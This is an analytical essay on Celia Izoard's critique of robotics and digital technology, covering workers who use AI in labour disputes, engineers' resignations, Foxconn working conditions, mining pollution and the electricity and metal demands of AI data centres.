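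The harm done in mines and factories is the hardest part of Izoard's case for defenders of the neutrality thesis to answer, because good use can't undo it. Carbou gives the absurd example of a technology that runs on human sacrifice, which nobody would call neutral. But making any tool does some harm, including his knife. We therefore have to ask how large the harm is and whether the benefit justifies it, which requires looking at uses again.

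### Workers who use AI to defend their rights

Recent uses of AI in France give some support to the view that technology is neutral. In Hors Série's *Une intelligence artificielle au service des dominés ?*, published in November 2026, Selim Derkaoui reports on people who use AI against employers and institutions. Mélanie, a hospital care assistant, had a stroke and wanted the authorities to recognise that her working conditions had contributed to it. Management delayed reporting the stroke and then contested the link. Her son suggested that she ask an AI, which gave her the relevant legal principle, the people to contact and the documents to collect. Her union then checked the answer.

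Samia used AI to prepare a detailed case for extending her sick leave, and her doctor took her more seriously. Larbi, an older man looking for a lawyer to help him at an employment tribunal, said AI let him imitate "the language of the powerful". In these cases, a technology that large firms control gave ordinary people some independence from doctors, administrators and employers. Izoard's letter barely allows for this possibility. However, the letter is about robots, and she has not answered Derkaoui.

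His evidence is personal stories, mostly successful ones, and doesn't show how often AI gives people bad legal advice. He accepts the main criticisms, including surveillance, job losses and discriminatory bias, and calls AI a crutch for people whom unions and public services can't reach quickly enough. Carbou uses the same image to warn that people who lean on a crutch for too long forget how to walk without one. That seems a small danger for Mélanie, who had no legal expertise to lose. His worry about standards is more serious. If most claimants submit polished, well-argued files, officials may come to expect them, and people who can't or won't use AI will be worse off than before.

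Derkaoui's examples show that use matters a great deal, at least for a general-purpose tool. They don't show that design is irrelevant, because the people in them benefited from a system that anyone can question in ordinary language. They also don't rebut Izoard's objection to production. A chatbot that answers anyone's questions is also very different from a driverless car, which has a fixed job and usually a fixed owner.

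### *Merci de changer de métier*

In *Merci de changer de métier*, subtitled "letters to the humans who are robotising the world", Izoard challenges a whole profession rather than Souères alone. The book combines satire with analysis. She asks her readers who really wants companion robots for old people, and whether employees or company heads dream of the automated factory. She also repeats much of what she wrote to Souères about the roboticist's freedom.

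Izoard treats the driverless car as a prime example of needless automation. It needs cameras, radar, lasers, an on-board computer and data centres to do what a human driver does with senses and experience. She traces the project to the US military's preference for sending robots to war, to billionaires tired of traffic jams and to companies that want to save on drivers' wages. She argues that industry then presented it to the public as a matter of road safety and ecology. Even before the cars arrive, she says, the project lets politicians put off decisions about public transport and absorbs money for greener travel.

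Izoard's point about public transport still deserves attention, but she was too quick to dismiss safety. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are the company's own figures. Still, an engineer who took Izoard's advice in 2020 may have missed a chance to save lives, as well as avoiding a part in the harm.

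The book ends with Olivier Lefebvre's resignation from a driverless-car start-up. Other French engineers and graduates have since made similar choices, and an e-book from the news site Mediapart collects their texts, including "Déserter l'ingénierie" (deserting engineering). It also covers the shock to agricultural colleges after students at AgroParisTech publicly called on others to desert.

### Whether engineers should quit

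The obvious objection is that someone else will take the job. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the programme continued, and other companies, including Palantir, took up the work.

Izoard comes closest to addressing this objection when Souères's colleague claims that Aldebaran would have managed without the laboratory. Her answer, that the researchers would still be serving private firms, doesn't show that anything would change if they left. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a better answer in a 1973 essay. He imagined George, a chemist who can take a job in a weapons laboratory or leave it to a keener rival, and thought George could rightly refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.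 Wiener reasoned in much the same way in 1947, when he publicly refused to send one of his papers to an engineer working on guided missiles. This reasoning defends a person's right to leave. If Izoard also wants to stop the machines, she needs many specialists to leave together, or employers who can't easily replace those who leave.

Engineers who stay may be able to improve what their employers build, and if all the scrupulous ones left, only the less scrupulous would design the machines. Izoard doesn't address this argument directly in the letter, but her image of the yard suggests she thinks insiders have little freedom to change things. Noble's history supports both sides. Engineers inside General Electric invented a system that kept machinists at the centre of production, but they couldn't make industry adopt it. Insiders have more influence where they can also choose which designs go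 ahead, or where unions and regulators back them.

It is also hard to say how much blame any one engineer deserves when so many people contribute, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The letter names the European Commission, the French state, several laboratory departments, Aldebaran and the home-care agencies. Izoard answers by calling Souères one of the main actors in the robotisation of care. That exaggerates his part, since he didn't decide what Aldebaran sold or what hours the agencies gave their carers. But he is still responsible for his share. He knew what Romeo was for, and permanent CNRS researchers are civil servants, so he could probably have declined the project at less risk than a start-up employee. It is fair to ask him to account for taking part, but not for everything an agency might later do with a robot.

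Lefebvre's resignation shows that an engineer can leave, but one person's example doesn't settle any of these objections. Souères might be better placed to discuss them, especially now that he helps direct a national robotics programme and has more influence over which research gets funded. He doesn't appear to have published a reply to her letter.

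## The factories and mines behind robots and AI

Izoard sets out her main objection to care robots in the letter that dzecniv reposted. She tells Souères that his research would eventually put a machine in the home of every old person in the rich countries, and that making such objects is destroying the natural world. She lists pollution from rare-earth mines, water contaminated by electronics factories, plastic and rising electricity use. She then asks whether France would still have drinking water and farmland if it did all the work behind its electronics at home, including the mining, assembly and waste disposal.

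Izoard gives no quantities, so the thought experiment can't prove its conclusion, but it does make clear that French buyers avoid most of the damage because it happens elsewhere. It is weaker as an argument against robots in particular. According to a presentation at GreenDays, a French research meeting on computing and energy, the world's 4 million robots accounted for about 0.015% of industrial energy use in 2023. There is a stronger case against their materials, since recyclers recover little of them and a robot in every home would mean far more machines. Izoard also writes that the electronics of thirty or forty years earlier was already unsustainable. That criticism would apply to the hospital scanners of 1985 as well as the games consoles, and she has been more selective since.

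### From "electronic" to "digital"

Izoard told Contretemps that the French used to speak of *électronique*, a word for machines and components. They came to prefer *informatique* (computing) and then *numérique* (digital), which refer to the abstract, mathematical side of the same technologies. She thinks this helped people forget that digital devices are physical objects, made in factories from mined materials and later thrown away. According to Mainieri, a smartphone contains more than fifty metals. Izoard, citing the phone maker Fairphone, says a smartphone's parts come from over a thousand factories. She finds the denial of this physical reality strongest around screens and AI, which she calls "the fetishes of fetishes". Marx similarly used "fetish" for goods whose buyers forget the labour behind them.

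A change of vocabulary is weak evidence of denial, because people can say "digital" and still know that their phone was made in a factory. Her remark about AI is also out of date. The sociologist Marquet (2026) describes data centres as having gone from invisible to strategic in the title of his paper, *D’invisibles à stratégiques, quelles politiques d’aménagement pour les centres de données ?*, and French public bodies now study their consumption. But most of this attention goes to the electricity that data centres use once they are running, and much less goes to the mines and factories that Izoard cares about.

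She has written very little about AI itself. The remark about fetishes is her most direct statement on it, and she doesn't appear to have published a sustained argument about generative AI. But in January 2025 she told the weekly Politis, in an interview that the campaign group Attac republished, that "mines for the transition" are often just as much mines for data centres, planes and satellites. Her case against AI therefore has to be inferred mostly from her case against electronics in general.

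### The workers at Foxconn

*La Machine est ton seigneur et ton maître* was Izoard's first book about where electronics come from. Its three authors are Yang, the poet Xu Lizhi and the sociologist Jenny Chan (Jobin 2017, *Yang, Jenny Chan, Xulizhi, La machine est ton seigneur et ton maître*). Yang and Xu worked at Foxconn. Izoard compiled the French text and translated it from English. Chan was part of a wider effort to document the company. Researchers from mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong began investigating Foxconn sites in nine Chinese cities in the summer of 2010 (Florence 2022, *CHAN, Jenny, Mark SELDEN, and Pun NGAI. 2020. Dying for an iPhone*).

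They started because of a wave of suicides. Grégoire (2016), in *The damned of electronics*, writes that eighteen young workers tried to kill themselves within a few months that year, and that four survived. One survivor, Tian Yu, a 17-year-old from the countryside, was left paralysed from the waist down, New Politics reports. She had worked at the Longhua plant in Shenzhen for 37 days. She described twelve-hour days, impossible production targets and supervisors who humiliated her. When she arrived, Foxconn gave her a number, F9347140, and urged her in its handbook to "embark on a magnificent life". The book's title comes from another worker, who said the machines had turned people into their appendages and servants, a harsher version of the deskilling Izoard describes in garages.

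Foxconn employed close to a million people in 2010, and its defenders pointed out that fourteen deaths were below the Chinese average for a population of that size. The comparison is poor because the national figure includes old and seriously ill people, while these were young workers at a few sites. It also does not address what Tian Yu said about her hours and supervisors.

Izoard ended the book with an essay on Silicon Valley's "Chinese shadows". She told Contretemps she was most struck that Foxconn had made most of what people call digital for forty years, and that Western media named it only after the suicides. She exaggerates somewhat. Grégoire puts Foxconn's share at half of the electronic equipment sold worldwide, and says its name had appeared in the financial pages before then. Still, few iPhone owners could have named the company that assembled their phones.

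Later events support both reform and Izoard's distrust of it. Foxconn cut overtime, allowed wage increases and restrained its supervisors, so public pressure improved conditions without changing the phones. It also put nets over its dormitory windows. Apple praised the changes and then, according to Grégoire, gave iPhone 6 work to a Chinese competitor that paid less. Suicides at Foxconn continued, including Xu Lizhi's in 2014.

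Automation may remove some of these jobs. Chan describes a Chinese government policy of replacing people with robots, backed by subsidies and bank loans. Electronics has overtaken the car industry as the main user of robots. Fewer people would then do the work that Tian Yu described, though many would lose the wage they had left their villages to earn. Building the robots would also require metals.

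### Metals in chips and data centres

In *La Ruée minière au XXIe siècle*, which is mostly about the energy transition, Izoard argues that governments use the transition to justify mines that also supply digital industries, aerospace and arms makers. The journalist Bourboulon summarises the book and several interviews in *Des métaux pour sauver la planète ?*, which Izoard checked. Izoard calls data centres a bottomless pit for metals. Each contains billions of components made of dozens of metals, as well as tonnes of backup batteries that contain lithium, cobalt and nickel. She says that companies such as Amazon replace their servers every three years. That figure was too low, since Amazon's accounts for 2024 assumed that its servers would last six years, but the pressure she describes to replace them is real. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment to five years, partly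 because AI hardware was changing so fast.

The metals come from ore that contains very little of them. A copper mine may crush rock into powder that is 0.4% copper, use machinery and chemicals to concentrate it to 20–30%, then refine it to over 99.9%. The rest becomes waste, some of it toxic for centuries. Rare earths are harder to refine because many similar elements have to be separated from one another and from radioactive thorium and uranium.

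Recycling recovers only part of this. A chip may hold a few micrograms of gold or arsenic, and most metals are too thinly spread to be worth recovering. Izoard visited the Horne smelter in Rouyn-Noranda, Quebec, North America's largest recycler of electronics. It recovered copper and the most precious of the roughly fifty metals in the devices, such as gold and platinum. In 2022 the town's residents realised how much arsenic the government had let the smelter emit. Bourboulon quotes Izoard as saying it was 300 times the legal limit, but the permit at that time allowed about 33 times Quebec's standard.

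Her figures for mining as a whole also need care. Izoard told Contretemps that mining causes 8% of emissions, while Bourboulon gives 15–20% of carbon emissions. Both can be right only if they cover different activities. Steelmaking alone produces about 7% of energy-related carbon dioxide, so the total depends heavily on whether smelters and steelworks count as mining. Mainieri's figure of 8–10% is a share of the world's energy use rather than emissions.

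Izoard also says that contamination from mines threatens the health of 23 million people. This number comes from a 2023 study in *Science*, led by Mark Macklin, which modelled how metals travel down rivers from mines. It is the number of people living on affected floodplains, not the number who have fallen ill, and it includes people living downstream of mines that closed long ago.

### Whether a mine can be responsible

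Izoard rejects the idea of responsible mining. At Bou-Azzer in Morocco, which produces "responsible" cobalt for electric cars, Mainieri reports that miners and residents suffer from cancer, neurological disease and heart disease. At Glomel in Brittany, the company Imerys says its mine has almost no effect on the environment. Izoard sampled river sediment downstream of the mine and upstream of stations that pump drinking water, and found nickel at 20 to 60 times the guideline values for healthy rivers. She blames the company's monitoring of itself.

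These cases show that a label or a location in Europe doesn't make a mine clean. But independent inspectors would fix the fault Izoard found at Glomel, and rules have made a difference elsewhere. Chile banned the most dangerous common type of mine-waste dam in 1970, after a collapse. Brazil banned it only in 2019, after a dam of that type failed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Even with better rules and good inspectors, though, a copper mine has to store more than 99% of the rock it crushes, because the ore contains so little copper. Izoard also says that two-thirds of mines are in areas where drought threatens the water supply.

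The journalist Guillaume Pitron, who wrote *La Guerre des métaux rares*, wants Europe to reopen mines under its own environmental standards. Izoard accuses him of giving industry an argument against local opponents. Yet her thought experiment about France comes close to his reasoning, since he argues that people with mines at home would see the damage done to make their devices. Her best answer to him is that unless consumption falls, the new mines will add to those abroad rather than replace them. By her figure, Europe produces only 3% of the minerals it consumes, and a 2024 European law aims to extract 10% of its critical raw materials at home by 2030.

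Dietrich introduces an issue of the journal *Entreprises et Histoire* on whether a mine can be responsible. The contributors find persistent conflicts between economic aims and social and environmental costs, but these conflicts do not show that every mine is unacceptable.

Mainieri's review of Izoard's book is largely favourable, and he repeats without question her calculation that electric cars for the whole of France would take a year of the world's cobalt and two years of its lithium. The calculation makes the task look harder than it is, because France would replace its cars over many years and nearly half of new electric-car batteries now contain no cobalt. Electric cars also replace oil, which has to be extracted too. Her argument is stronger against AI data centres, because they don't replace coal or oil extraction.

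### How much AI consumes

Estimates of electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures Marquet reports, and from Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations. The Shift Project, a think tank on decarbonisation, also gives estimates in *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2025) and its 2026 update.

| | Recent use | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
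| All data centres | 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of world electricity (IEA, in Marquet) | About double (IEA, in Marquet); 1,250–1,500 TWh (The Shift Project) |
| AI | Under 0.2% of world electricity (Ifri); 15% of data-centre use in 2025 (The Shift Project) | At least 35% of data-centre use (The Shift Project) |

Information and communication technology uses 9% of the world's electricity, according to Ifri, and in 2025 AI accounted for only a small part of that. AI still matters because consumption is growing quickly. Data centres' electricity use rose by 7% a year between 2014 and 2019 and by 13% a year over the following five years. The Shift Project projects that, if current trends continue, AI alone would use roughly 440 to 525 TWh in 2030, compared with about 440 TWh for the whole of France now. These projections include cryptocurrency, which the IEA's figure of 415 TWh excludes.

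Metals follow a similar pattern, though the estimates are rougher and cover all data centres, not AI alone. The IEA estimated in 2025 that by 2030 data centres could need about 2% of the copper the world now uses, 3% of the rare earths and 11% of the gallium, a metal used in some chips and power equipment. Buildings, power grids and vehicles use much more copper, and most rare earths that go into magnets end up in motors and turbines. Gallium looks like the exception, but producers get it as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so using less of it would hardly reduce mining.

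Data centres also use a larger share of electricity in the places where they cluster than world averages suggest. In Ireland, they used about 22% of metered electricity in 2024. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warns in *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025) that AI is increasing pressure on water, rare metals and land as well as electricity, though it thinks improvements made possible by AI could offset part of this pressure.

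### Stopping AI or limiting it

Izoard is inconsistent about what to do. She told Contretemps that the material facts people ignore about technology "should oblige us to stop everything". In the passages that Bourboulon quotes, she asks instead for a choice between uses, such as hospital scanners and flying taxis. She wants companies to be required to publish a metal footprint, similar to a carbon footprint, and proposes local assemblies to plan the use of minerals.

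The second position is easier to defend. AI's present share of electricity and metals is too small to justify stopping it while much larger uses, such as heavy private cars, continue. But nearly every product accounts for a small share of the total, so this doesn't excuse AI. Cleaner supply would help people who live beside mines or work at Foxconn, but it can't offset demand that keeps doubling. The figures therefore support limits on growth, such as caps on new data centres' electricity use and rules that make servers last longer.

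A government could steer lithium towards buses rather than two-tonne cars, but choosing between uses of AI would be harder because the same chips can be used to help a radiologist or to write advertisements. A metal footprint wouldn't show which use matters more. It would also be open to Izoard's objection to carbon accounting, which she thinks turns a political question into a technical one and lets people treat the loss of a forest where others live as a number to be traded.

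Local assemblies would have power over some of this. Marquet has studied data centres in three French places, including Fouju, in Seine-et-Marne. An assembly there could weigh a project's demand for land and electricity against other needs. If it refused the project, the company could build in another country, just as France now leaves its mining to others. The assembly would also have no say over a copper mine in Chile and would not include the people who live near it. Companies would find national or European limits much harder to escape.
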